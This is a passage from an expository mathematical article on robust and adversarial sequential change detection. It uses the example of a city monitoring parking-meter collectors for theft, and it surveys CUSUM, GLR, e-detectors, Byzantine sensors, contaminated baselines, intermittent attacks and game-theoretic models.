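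In the limit of large $\gamma$, the GLR test is as fast as a CUSUM that knows the amount. At realistic values it can be much slower, because fitting the amount in hindsight can make ordinary noise look like theft. The fitted ratio averages more than one on honest days, so the inspector's bet is no longer fair and the city needs a higher threshold. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, simulated both tests for $\gamma = 1000$. The GLR test took 12.4 days to catch a 200-dollar thief, compared with 10.5 for the CUSUM that knew the amount. It took 496 days to catch a 20-dollar thief, compared with 243 for the CUSUM.

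The GLR test also takes a lot of computation, because the best-fitting amount changes every day and the monitor has to redo the calculation for every possible starting day. Monitors usually reduce the work by considering only starting days within a recent window, which should be at least as long as the expected delay. If the city looks back only 100 days, it discards most of the evidence against a thief whom the full test would take 600 days to catch.

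Averaging the likelihood ratio over possible thefts avoids the problem of hindsight. Suppose the inspector splits each morning's dollar equally among three bets, on thefts of 20, 60 and 200 dollars a day. Each bet is fair on honest days, so the total stake is fair too, and an alarm threshold of $\gamma$ still guarantees the average run length. If the thief takes 200 dollars a day, at worst the bet on that amount has to reach $\gamma$ alone, starting with a third of the money, which is equivalent to a full-sized bet reaching $3\gamma$. This adds about $\log 3/D(f_1\|f_0)$ to the delay, or 2.2 days for the 200-dollar thief and up to 220 days for the 20-dollar thief. The delay is slightly longer for amounts between the bets. For example, a 100-dollar theft gives the 60-dollar bet a drift of 0.105 a day, compared with 0.125 for a perfectly matched bet.

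Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, combine estimation with CUSUM's simple daily update. Each day, the monitor uses the previous $w$ days' figures to estimate the theft, then computes the new day's likelihood ratio for that estimate and adds its logarithm to the CUSUM statistic, resetting at zero as usual. Because the estimate doesn't use the new day's figure, the ratio still averages one on honest days. Xie et al. prove that the delay is close to $\log\gamma/D(f_1\|f_0)$ for large $\gamma$ if the window grows with $\gamma$, but more slowly than $\log\gamma$.

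That result holds for a theft of fixed size, and an adaptive thief can exploit the window. If the estimate is the plain average of $w$ shortfalls, its error has variance $1/w$, and Wu and Yang's formula gives an average drift of

$$\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2w}.$$

With a ten-day window, the drift against a thief who takes 200 dollars a day is 0.45 instead of 0.5, a small loss. But the drift is negative for any theft below about 63 dollars a day. The paper also proposes running several windows in parallel. That would help here, but even with the longest window the drift would be negative for some small thefts.

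### Preparing for the least favourable theft

The city can prepare for the theft that is hardest to detect instead of estimating the actual theft. Unnikrishnan and colleagues allow one class of possible distributions for honest behavior and another for theft. The monitor must minimize the worst-case delay over both classes while meeting the false-alarm limit for every honest distribution.

Let $\bar f_0$ be a law from the honest class and $\underline f_1$ a law from the theft class, and let $L^*$ be their log-likelihood ratio. The pair is least favourable if no honest law makes large values of $L^*(X)$ more likely than $\bar f_0$ does, and no theft law makes them less likely than $\underline f_1$ does. Loosely speaking, a least favourable pair consists of the honest law and the theft law that are closest to each other.

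If such a pair exists, the ordinary CUSUM built for it solves the problem under some technical conditions. The daily increments tend to be smaller under any other honest law, so false alarms come later, and larger under any other theft law, so detection comes sooner. Both worst cases therefore occur at the least favourable pair, where CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. For Shiryaev's criterion, Unnikrishnan and colleagues could prove the matching result only when the honest law is known. An honest law with smaller increments leaves the statistic lower when the theft begins, which lengthens the delay. This difficulty doesn't arise under Lorden's criterion, which already assumes the worst possible record before the theft.

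If the thief takes between 20 and 600 dollars a day, the least favourable theft is 20 dollars. For large $\gamma$, preparing for 20 dollars can make the delay against a 200-dollar thief up to 5.3 times the optimum. In the simulations at $\gamma = 1000$ it only doubled the delay, from 10.5 days to 21.5. Multiplying the simulated delays by the daily theft gives the total stolen, in dollars:

| Theft per day | CUSUM that knows the amount | CUSUM built for 20 dollars | GLR test |
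|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 9,900 |
| 40 | 4,500 | 4,700 | 7,400 |
| 80 | 3,500 | 4,400 | 4,600 |
| 120 | 2,800 | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| 200 | 2,100 | 4,300 | 2,500 |

Under the robust test, the total stolen hardly depends on how much the thief takes each day. The statistic changes by $0.1X - 0.005$ a day, so it is nearly a running count of the missing money, and the alarm sounds when a little over 4,000 dollars is missing. The GLR test does better against large thefts, but a thief who knows that the city uses it can take 20 dollars a day and steal twice as much in total as under the robust test.

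A thief who takes less than 20 dollars a day falls outside the assumed class, but wouldn't gain by it here. At $\gamma = 1000$, a thief whose daily amount is known to the city gets the most by taking $3.3/\sqrt\gamma$, or about 21 dollars, which is almost exactly the amount this test is built for. The Brownian formulas suggest that building the test for the thief's best amount is a good approach in general. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, that amount is 6.60 dollars. If the city builds its CUSUM for it, no thief who takes a steady sum can expect more than about 15,400 dollars, the same maximum as if the city knew the sum. Under the test built for 200 dollars, the maximum is 58,000. However, the city now detects large thefts more slowly, so a thief who takes 200 dollars a day gets about 13,200 dollars instead of 3,000.

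The least favourable change thus depends on whether the city wants to limit delay or damage. If it wants to limit only delay, the least favourable change is the smallest one in the class. If the class includes arbitrarily small changes, some of them are covert, and no test detects those much before $\gamma$.

In a more complicated system, it can be difficult to find the change that is hardest to detect. Jin and Lai, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hypothesis Testing*, study an attacker who can alter each observation by a limited amount before the monitor sees it. For a single yes-or-no decision, the best attack minimizes the total absolute difference between the two distributions' outcome probabilities. They suggest that a monitor of a stream could use the same method to predict which distribution an attacker would choose. The answer might differ somewhat for a long stream, where the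 KL divergence determines the detection delay.

The worst case can also determine which data source to monitor. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) consider a monitor that can use only one of several data sources at a time and has a budget for each. They rank the sources by how well each would reveal the change that is hardest for it to detect. In their example, a worn-out camera ranks below a microphone because the faintest intrusion on video looks almost like background clutter, even if most intrusions are easy to see.

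### Betting without a model of theft

The tests so far need a fairly exact law for honest takings. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, do without one. An e-detector is a nonnegative running score $M_n$ that, on average, grows no faster than time while the agent is honest:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\tau]$$

for every stopping rule $\tau$ and every law $P$ in a chosen class of honest behaviour. If the city raises the alarm at the first day $T$ on which $M_n \ge \gamma$, then

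$$\gamma \le \mathbb{E}_P[M_T] \le \mathbb{E}_P[T].$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector for a single honest law, and this is the earlier proof with the likelihood ratio taken out.

To build one for a whole class, the inspector needs a daily factor $L_n \ge 0$ whose average, given the past, is at most one under every honest law in the class. The update is then the familiar one, $M_n = (1+M_{n-1})L_n$. Suppose the city knows only that a route brings in between 0 and 4,000 dollars a day and that honest takings average at least 2,000, whatever has happened before. Then $X$ lies between −10 and 10, and a simple factor is

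$$L_n = 1 + 0.1\,X_n .$$

The factor can't be negative, and its average under honest behavior is at most one. A day that comes in 300 dollars short raises the stake by 15%. The city doesn't need to assume that the daily amounts follow a bell curve, have a constant spread or are independent.

This freedom barely slows the detection of small thefts but greatly slows that of large ones. If the takings follow the bell curve, a 20-dollar theft makes the logarithm of the stake grow by about 0.005 a day, the same as with the exact likelihood ratio. A 200-dollar theft makes it grow by 0.09 a day instead of 0.5, so at $\gamma = 10{,}000$ detection could take up to about 100 days instead of 15. A larger multiplier would catch the large thefts sooner, but one much above 0.1 could make $L_n$ negative on a very good day. Shin and colleagues use bets that adapt to the actual variance, and average several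 of them to cover different sizes of change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of bets needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between honest and changed behaviour.

Their running example is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the team's average points margin was at most −1 before any improvement and that no game had a margin above 80. With $\gamma = 1000$ games, the test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

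The false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the change, because it concerns the average run length when no change occurs. It therefore holds even against the adversary Shin and colleagues describe, who watches the data and uses them to choose when to change and what the new distribution will be. Their bounds on the detection delay, however, cover only certain kinds of distribution and assume that data after the change are independent of the earlier data, so they do not apply to an adversary who reacts to past data.

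A loose definition of honesty also lets the agent steal a little and still count as honest. If a route brings in an average of 2,050 dollars a day and the city defines honesty as an average of at least 2,000, the collector can take 50 dollars a day and still meet the definition. The guarantee against false alarms then applies to the thief too, who can expect to go at least $\gamma$ days before an alarm. The city has to weigh this against the risk that a stricter definition would lead it to accuse honest collectors whose routes bring in slightly less.

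### A few false entries

A collector who fills in the count sheet can also write down false numbers. In the standard model, introduced by the statistician Peter Huber, each figure is genuine with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise comes from a distribution that the adversary chooses. The classes of honest and theft distributions then contain every such mixture.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues work out the least favourable pair for this case with $\mu = 1$. The resulting test is a CUSUM that limits each day's likelihood ratio from above and below. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, their equations give limits of about $\pm 0.95$ on the logarithm. The city treats any shortfall above 290 dollars as 290, and any surplus above 90 dollars as 90. One forged entry can no longer cause an alarm or cancel weeks of evidence. At $\gamma = 1000$, this protection raises the delay for a 200-dollar thief from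 about 10 days to 15. Protection against 0.5% false entries raises it only to about 11.

Huber's model fixes the false entries' distribution in advance, whereas a real forger would look at the record first. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) rescales the capped ratio so that the bet stays fair or favors the collector, even if each day's contamination depends on everything before it. The proof holds when $\varepsilon$ is below half the total variation distance between the two laws (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event). This limit is 19% of entries for a 200-dollar theft and 2%, or about five days in a working year, for a 20-dollar theft.

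Detection becomes impossible with somewhat more forgery than that. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $V/(1+V)$, where $V$ is the total variation distance, the forger can make the sheets from honest and dishonest periods follow exactly the same distribution. The 20-dollar theft is both harder to detect and much easier to cover up, since hiding it this way takes false entries on fewer than 4% of days, compared with 28% for the 200-dollar theft.

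### Dishonest sensors

The city can protect itself by getting figures from several people. Suppose a supervisor skims 200 dollars a day from each of five routes, a different clerk counts the money from each route, and the clerks' figures are independent. One clerk is the supervisor's accomplice and can report anything, which makes him what engineers call a Byzantine source.

If all five clerks were honest, the best test would add up their log-likelihood ratios in one CUSUM. A single accomplice can defeat this test by reporting a surplus of 300 dollars every day. During the theft, the other four reports add $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ a day to the sum on average, and the accomplice's report subtracts 2.

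The accomplice can also cause false alarms when there is no theft. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) studies one dishonest sensor out of $N$ that fakes a signal $N$ times the expected size. In the example, the accomplice reports being 1,000 dollars short every day. The combined statistic then rises as fast as if all five routes were losing money, so the time to a false alarm grows linearly with the threshold instead of exponentially. To keep that time above $\gamma$, the city must make the threshold proportional to $\gamma$. By the paper's formulas, the delay in detecting a real theft under the same attack is more than a third of the time to a false alarm.

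A simple rule restores the logarithmic delay. The city runs a separate CUSUM test on each clerk's figures and acts once two clerks' tests have raised alarms. The accomplice can cause only one alarm, so a false accusation also requires a false alarm from an honest clerk's figures. With up to $M$ accomplices, the city waits for $M+1$ alarms.

This rule wastes evidence, because it makes no use of the agreement among the other clerks. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* analyses two alternatives for an adversary who knows the change time and sees all the honest data:

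- In a voting rule, the city acts when $d$ of the separate CUSUM statistics are above a common threshold at the same time.
- In Low-Sum-CUSUM, the city discards the $M$ largest statistics and acts when the sum of the rest reaches a threshold.

If an accomplice forges a high figure, Low-Sum-CUSUM discards it. If the accomplice forges a low one, the statistic contributes nothing and the city discards an honest clerk's figure instead. Let $B$ be the number of honest clerks whose routes the theft affects. For large $\gamma$, the delay is about

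$$\frac{\log\gamma}{(B-M)\,D(f_1\|f_0)} .$$

With one accomplice, four affected honest clerks and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, that delay is 6.1 days, compared with 18.4 for the second-alarm rule and 3.7 for five clerks known to be honest. The voting rule has the same delay as Low-Sum-CUSUM if $d = B$, but the city has to know $B$ to set $d$ this way. But when honest clerks outnumber accomplices by only one, waiting for $M+1$ alarms is strictly better than voting, which is strictly better than Low-Sum-CUSUM.

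Each accomplice thus deprives the city of two clerks' worth of evidence, the accomplice's own and one honest clerk's. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, prove that no rule can avoid this. In their attack, an accomplice reports invented thefts while the supervisor is honest and normal takings once the theft begins. If we pair each accomplice with an honest clerk, one of the two reports a loss and the other doesn't, both before and after the change. The change only swaps their roles, so the city learns nothing from the pair if it doesn't know which clerk is which. Only the $B-M$ unpaired clerks provide evidence. Since the voting rule reaches this limit, one-bit reports of "above" or "below" are as good as the full figures when $\gamma$ is large.

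So five clerks can tolerate at most two accomplices, and with two, the city detects a theft from all five routes no faster than one trusted clerk would. A strategic supervisor can do better by choosing which routes to skim. With one accomplice, the supervisor can skim from only the accomplice's route and one other. Only one honest clerk then sees a loss, so $B$ no longer exceeds $M$ and none of these rules guarantees quick detection.

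### A baseline that the agent has shaped

All these tests depend on a description of honest behaviour, which usually comes from past data that the collector may also have handled. Suppose the city spends a year measuring normal takings while the collector pockets 20 dollars a day. It will conclude that the route brings in 1,980 dollars a day. The collector can then go on taking 20 dollars without producing any evidence, and a later increase to 120 dollars will look like a theft of 100.

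An agent can also falsify the baseline in the other direction to discredit the test. If the collector inflates the figures by 20 dollars during the trial year, later honest takings look like a 20-dollar theft. For the CUSUM built for 200-dollar thefts, the average run length falls from 10,000 days to about 2,800. If the collector inflates the figures by more than 100 dollars, the statistic drifts upward on honest data. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) illustrates that only a very high threshold can then keep false alarms rare.

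If the agent can falsify only some of the baseline days, a more robust estimate, such as the median, reduces the error. Suppose the collector reports zero takings on 10 days out of 250. The average falls by about 80 dollars, but the median falls by only about 10. Ordinary sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but this 10-dollar error remains if the share of false days stays the same. Changes that are small compared with it can therefore go undetected however much data the city collects.

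Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, made this limit precise for a shift in a mean. They consider adversaries who hide real changes or create spurious ones, and find a sharp boundary between detectable and undetectable changes that depends on the contaminated share $\varepsilon$. Most such work analyzes complete records afterwards. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) studies a live stream with unknown means and false entries both before and after the change, and describes this problem as relatively unexplored.

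Another approach is to learn normal behaviour from the stream itself. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, start from a broad family of laws without specifying which ones honest data follow. They compute the evidence for a change against each possible unchanging law and take the smallest value, so the alarm comes only when no single law fits the whole record. They prove that the average run length is controlled and that, under suitable assumptions, the delay is close to the best possible for large $\gamma$.

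Conformal methods assume no family of laws. In their simplest form, they rank each day's figure among all the figures so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. After a change, the new figures cluster at one end of the ranking, but they also join the record used for comparison, so later figures stand out less. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay of standard conformal methods can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt\gamma$, and gives new versions that reduce it to about $\log\gamma/D(f_1\|f_0)$.

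Both methods need an honest period at the start. If the collector steals the same amount from the first day, the whole record follows one distribution and there is no change to detect. A city that keeps updating its baseline is vulnerable even after an honest start. Suppose it recalculates normal takings each year from the previous year's records, and the collector raises the daily theft by 20 dollars each year. Within any one year, the shift is only 20 dollars, while the CUSUM is designed to detect 200-dollar thefts. The collector has a nearly two-in-three chance of avoiding an alarm for five years, by which time he is taking 100 dollars a day and has stolen 75,000 dollars in total.

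Methods for handling false entries don't help here because they protect against a few badly wrong days, and this collector makes every day slightly wrong. The city needs a baseline that the collector can't influence, such as data from similar routes with other collectors or from weeks when someone else empties the meters. In Buffalo, a test calibrated on data from the old coin machines during the eight years of theft would have treated the losses as normal.

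## Changes that end before the alarm

A collector can avoid detection without forged count sheets or accomplices by stealing for a week and then going back to honest work. When $\gamma = 10{,}000$, CUSUM takes at most 14.8 days on average to catch a 200-dollar thief, but that figure assumes the theft continues until the alarm. If the thief stops after five days, the statistic drifts down by 0.5 a day and is usually back near zero about a week later.

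### Bursts of 1, 5 and 15 days

Each day of a 200-dollar theft adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a burst of $n$ days adds $n/2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. The daily CUSUM threshold for $\gamma = 10{,}000$ is 7.36. The last column of the table is calculated with the statistic at zero when the burst begins.

| Length of burst | Total stolen (dollars) | Expected evidence | Standard deviation | Chance of an alarm during the burst |
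|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.2 | under 2% |
| 15 days | 3,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 | about 60% |

The thief could also take the 1,000 dollars in a single day. Starting from zero, this CUSUM raises an alarm after one day only if the takings are about 1,570 dollars short, so it would catch the thief that day about once in 500 attempts. Shewhart's rule with the same average run length raises an alarm when the takings are 744 dollars short, so it would catch the thief 90% of the time.

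Searching old records doesn't help much with small bursts. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) gives a threshold that also covers temporary changes. If the city checks $n$ days of records, a threshold of $\log((n+1)/\alpha)$ always keeps the false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha$. For a working year of 250 days and a 5% risk, the threshold is 8.5, far above the 2.5 expected from a five-day burst.

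### The chance of an alarm in time

If an alarm is useful only within $N$ days of the change, the natural measure of a rule is the probability that it meets this deadline:

$$\inf_{\nu\ge0}\;\mathbb{P}_\nu(T\le\nu+N \mid T>\nu).$$

This is Pollak's version, for a thief who fixes the date in advance. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, also defines Lorden's version, which takes the worst case over both the date and the record before the theft. For $N=1$, Shewhart's rule is exactly optimal under both versions if its false-alarm probability is $1/\gamma$ a day. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, it catches a one-day theft of 200 dollars with probability 0.3%, and no other rule can guarantee a higher probability.

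To match this, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, replace the average run length with the stricter limit on false alarms in any $m$ days:

$$\sup_{\ell\ge0}\;\mathbb{P}_\infty(T\le\ell+m \mid T>\ell)\le\alpha .$$

They prove that this limit forces the average run length to be at least $1+m(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9,991 days when $m=10$ and $\alpha=0.001$. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) uses the same kind of limit, with a 30-day window as an example.

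### When the duration is unknown

Sokolov and colleagues derive three tests from maximum likelihood, depending on what the city knows about the duration. All three use the probability distributions of honest and dishonest takings.

If the city knows nothing about the duration, it must consider every possible first and last day of theft. The largest log-likelihood ratio over all these pairs is the highest level that CUSUM has reached so far, so a test based on this ratio raises its alarm on the same day as ordinary CUSUM. If the city knows that a burst lasts at most $M$ days, it can use a window-limited CUSUM, which considers only starting days within the last $M$ days. If it knows the exact duration, it can add up the last $M$ log-likelihood ratios, which gives a finite moving average.

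Sokolov and colleagues tested these rules on normal data whose mean shifts by 1 for 5 to 10 observations, each length equally likely. In the coin example, a shift of this size corresponds to a 200-dollar thief. The table shows the chance of catching the thief before the burst ends, for the least favourable starting day. The moving average is their improved version, which adjusts the thresholds during the first few days of monitoring.

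| False-alarm chance in 10 days | Approximate average run length (days) | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Avoiding false alarms impairs detection much more when the theft is temporary than when it is permanent. Raising $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 10,000 days delays the detection of a permanent 200-dollar theft by less than five days, but it cuts CUSUM's chance of catching a short burst by almost two thirds. Knowing more about the burst's duration recovers only a small part of that loss.

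In *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021), Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues found that a modified CUSUM is optimal in their formulation, but that ordinary CUSUM and the moving average typically do almost as well in simulations. The moving average also has the advantage of not depending on the signal's strength. In the coin example, the city could just add up the last $M$ shortfalls, without guessing how much the thief takes.

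### The best rule for a fixed window

For windows longer than one observation, *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* derives an exactly optimal rule, though for the average starting day instead of the worst one. The rule uses a truncated Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

$$R^{(N)}_n=\sum_{k=n-N+1}^{n}\;\prod_{i=k}^{n}\Lambda_i .$$

In betting terms, the inspector still stakes a new dollar every morning but withdraws each bet after $N$ days. By then, an alarm would come too late for a theft that began on the day of the bet, so evidence of that theft no longer matters.

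For any stopping rule with a finite average run length, the average chance of an alarm in time is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[R^{(N)}_T\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]} .$$

The average gives each starting day a weight proportional to the chance that no false alarm has come before it. The numerator adds up the evidence for every theft that an alarm on day $T$ would catch in time, and the denominator counts the days on which a theft could have started. The best rule stops when $R^{(N)}_n$ reaches a threshold that depends on the last $N-1$ likelihood ratios. The threshold can't be constant because strong evidence from today will still be usable tomorrow, which makes waiting more attractive. Computing the threshold exactly is practical only for windows of two or perhaps three observations.

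In simulations with a two-day window, a mean shift of 1 and an average run length near 100, the optimal rule succeeded 19% of the time for the worst starting day tested. Shewhart's rule succeeded 18% of the time, CUSUM 10% and the ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts test 2%.

For long windows, a constant limit of $\gamma$ is good enough. If the window stays longer than $\log\gamma/D(f_1\|f_0)$ by a fixed proportion, the worst-case chance of success tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows. For the 200-dollar thief and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, this ratio is 18.4 days. With a window of that length, the proven lower bound on the chance of success is only about one half. The bound reaches 95% when the window is about 37 days.

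The monitor must know both laws and the length of the window, but not when the episodes start or how long they last. The theory assumes that every episode lasts at least $N$ days, so its guarantee doesn't cover a thief who knows $N$ and stops after $N-1$ days.

### A limited budget for hiding

Some agents can't end the change but can hide it for a while. Vasantam, Towsley and Veeravalli (2022), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks*, study an intruder whose presence raises the average reading of $M$ sensors. The intruder can reduce the visible shift by exerting effort $\theta$ in each time slot. In the simplest case, a total effort budget $A$ lasts $L=A/\theta$ slots, and then the full shift appears.

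The monitor adds up the $M$ readings in each slot and applies Shewhart's rule with a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$ per slot. If the intruder spreads the effort evenly over the sensors, each sensor shows a shift of $\mu_{\theta/M}$, and the chance of escaping an alarm in one slot is

$$q_\theta=\Phi\big(z_\alpha-\sqrt M\,\mu_{\theta/M}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The chance of escaping for $K$ slots is

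$$q_\theta^{\,L}\;q_0^{\,K-L}.$$

More effort hides the intruder better but exhausts the budget sooner. If extra effort has diminishing returns, Vasantam and colleagues prove that a single intermediate level is best, both for $L=A/\theta$ and for some other relations between effort and duration. Diminishing returns are also why the intruder should treat all sensors equally. To calculate the worst case, the monitor must know the budget and how effort reduces the shift. It doesn't need to know the effort the intruder chooses, because the rule only compares the total reading with a fixed limit.

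In one of their examples, 25 sensors keep the worst-case chance of missing the intruder over 15 slots below 5%. But the example allows a 10% chance of a false alarm in each slot. A monitor that raised alarms at random at this rate would miss the intruder only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of the time. With one false alarm per 10,000 slots, the formula implies that the same 25 sensors would miss the intruder about 99% of the time, even if it made no effort to hide.

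### Repeated bursts

A thief who gets away with one five-day burst will probably try another. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) analyses attackers who switch on and off to delay a CUSUM alarm. The attacker picks a level $h'$ below the threshold and alternates between

$$\frac{h'}{D(f_1\|f_0)}\ \text{days of attack}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{h'}{D(f_0\|f_1)}\ \text{days of rest}.$$

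On average, the statistic rises to $h'$ during the attack and returns to zero during the rest period. With $h'=2.5$, the 200-dollar thief steals for five days and then stays honest for five.

The schedule keeps the statistic below the threshold only on average, so random variation will eventually push it over. The collector takes an average of 100 dollars a day, and the statistic has no net drift over a full cycle. A steady theft of 100 dollars a day also produces no drift in this test, and the Brownian waiting-time equation then gives an expected delay of $h^2$, or about 73 days with $h=8.52$. The fixed schedule therefore brings in about as much as that steady theft, up to about 7,000 dollars, compared with 3,000 for stealing 200 dollars every day until the alarm. The swings within each cycle tend to trigger the alarm a little sooner than a steady theft would.

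Pauses are worth far more to a collector who can follow the statistic. Suppose the collector steals 200 dollars a day whenever the statistic is below 2.5 and is honest otherwise. The same Brownian equation gives an average of about 1,570 days until the alarm. The collector steals on nearly half of those days and takes about 150,000 dollars in total.

The city can counter both schemes by adding a second CUSUM designed to detect 100-dollar thefts, though this would cause more false alarms. In that test, a day of 200-dollar theft raises the statistic by 0.375 on average and an honest day lowers it by only 0.125, so the pauses no longer cancel the bursts of theft. The second test would catch either collector in about two months, unless the collector also tracked its statistic.

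### One irreversible act

Now suppose the collector plans to drive off with a full day's takings. The city would notice the missing 2,000 dollars at the next count, since the shortfall is ten standard deviations, but by then the collector and the money would be gone. Sokolov and colleagues make the same point about detecting a threat after it has hit its target.

Only an alarm before the theft could prevent it. Until the theft, the collector's takings have the same distribution as an honest collector's, so no procedure that uses only the takings can tell the two apart, and any alarm would be false. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm in the 15 days before the theft is only about 0.15%.

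An act that looks ordinary can also be hard to notice afterwards. Suppose an intruder needs only one request to copy a secret file, and no request is more than 50 times as probable under attack as in normal use. With a one-observation window, the average chance of detection is $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\Lambda_T]/\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$, which can't exceed $50/\gamma$. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 requests, so $\gamma = 10{,}000$, no test can guarantee more than a 0.5% chance of flagging the request when it arrives.

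The city's chances improve if the collector has to prepare, for example by leaving 200 dollars in the meters every day so that there is more to steal on the last day. The daily takings then fall short before the theft, and the figures for the three bursts apply to the preparation. Five days of preparation would probably go unnoticed, but 15 days would trigger the alarm about 60% of the time.

The theory of changes that pass through temporary phases covers this case. Zou and colleagues assume that the monitor knows how many phases there are and which law the data follow in each, but not how long they last. If the first phase lasts $d_1$ days and has divergence $I_1$ from normal behaviour, the best tests detect it before it ends, for large $\gamma$, when

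$$d_1 I_1>\log\gamma .$$

If the phase is shorter, its evidence still counts towards an alarm in the next phase. With divergence $I_2$ in that phase, the total delay is about

$$d_1+\frac{\log\gamma-d_1I_1}{I_2}.$$

That helps against a long theft that follows a short preparation, but not against a theft that ends within a day. To stop the collector from driving off, the city needs enough evidence from the first phase alone.

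A patient collector can make that evidence very small. Leaving 20 dollars a day in the meters for 150 days builds up the same 3,000 dollars as leaving 200 dollars a day for 15 days, but the expected evidence falls from 7.5 to 0.75. This is well below the threshold of about 4 for even a CUSUM built to detect 20-dollar shortfalls. If the collector prepares only by copying the key to the van, the takings contain no evidence, and the city would have to monitor the keys instead.

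## Games in which the agent profits until it is caught

A worst-case bound assumes the collector wants only to worsen the city's criterion, but most thieves want money. The 20-cent thief causes nearly the longest possible delay but gets only 1,900 dollars, so a thief who wants money would not choose that amount. A game gives the agent its own payoff, so the analysis can predict what the agent will do as well as limit the damage.

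In a game, each side's best plan depends on the other's. If the city builds its CUSUM for 200-dollar thefts, the thief does best by taking about 16 dollars a day. If the city then rebuilds the test for 16 dollars, the thief has a reason to change the amount again. These changes stop at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. By the Brownian formulas, a CUSUM built for thefts of 6.60 dollars a day and a thief who takes that amount form such a pair, at least if the thief must take a steady sum and the city must keep $\gamma$ at 10,000.

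A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss, and non-zero-sum otherwise. Theft is usually non-zero-sum, because an investigation costs the city money that the thief never receives. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a version with a single decision. The attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the loss from being detected, and the defender weighs detection against false alarms. The equilibria involve thresholds and randomization, which also appear when the theft continues over time.

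### The salami slicer

In Ekström and colleagues' game, the city doesn't know whether there is a thief. Let $\theta$ be 1 if there is one, which has probability $p$, and 0 if the collector is honest. The city sees only the balance

$$Y_t = W_t - \theta\int_0^t \lambda_s\,ds ,$$

where $W_t$ is a Brownian motion and $\lambda_s$ is the rate of theft. In the coin example, $Y_t$ is the route's takings to date compared with the honest average, in units of 200 dollars. The thief sees the noise and the thefts separately.

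At any time $T$, the city can pay $M$ to end all theft for good. It pays $M$ even if there was no thief. Both sides discount the future at rate $r$, so the thief maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^T e^{-rs}\lambda_s\,ds \;\Big|\; \theta = 1\Big]$$

and the city minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\theta\int_0^T e^{-rs}\lambda_s\,ds + e^{-rT}M\Big],$$

where the last term is zero if the city never acts. There is no limit on false alarms in this game. A false alarm costs $M$, and the city decides how much of that risk to accept.

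Let $p_t$ be the city's current belief that a thief exists. Suppose the city assumes that a thief facing belief $p$ steals at rate $\lambda(p)$. It then expects the balance to fall by $\lambda(p)\,p$ a day on average, and it revises its belief when the balance does something else:

$$dp_t = -\lambda(p_t)\,p_t(1-p_t)\,\big[dY_t + \lambda(p_t)\,p_t\,dt\big].$$

The city grows more suspicious when the balance falls by more than expected, and less suspicious when it falls by less. How strongly the city reacts depends on the rate of theft it assumes, but the balance depends on the rate at which the thief actually steals. A thief can therefore reduce suspicion by stealing less than the city expects.

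Let $v(p)$ be the amount that the thief expects to take from now on when the belief is $p$. If the thief steals one more unit of money, he gains 1 immediately and raises the belief by $\lambda p(1-p)$. Since $v$ falls as suspicion rises, the second effect costs him something. The net gain per unit stolen is

$$1 + \lambda(p)\,p(1-p)\,v'(p).$$

If this were positive, the thief would steal as fast as possible. If it were negative, he would steal nothing, so the city would have no reason to react to shortfalls, and theft would then carry no penalty. Neither case is consistent with equilibrium, so the net gain must be zero:

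$$\lambda(p) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)\,v'(p)} .$$

The remaining terms of the thief's optimization problem must also balance. They describe how the value drifts when the thief steals nothing, and after substituting for $\lambda$ they give

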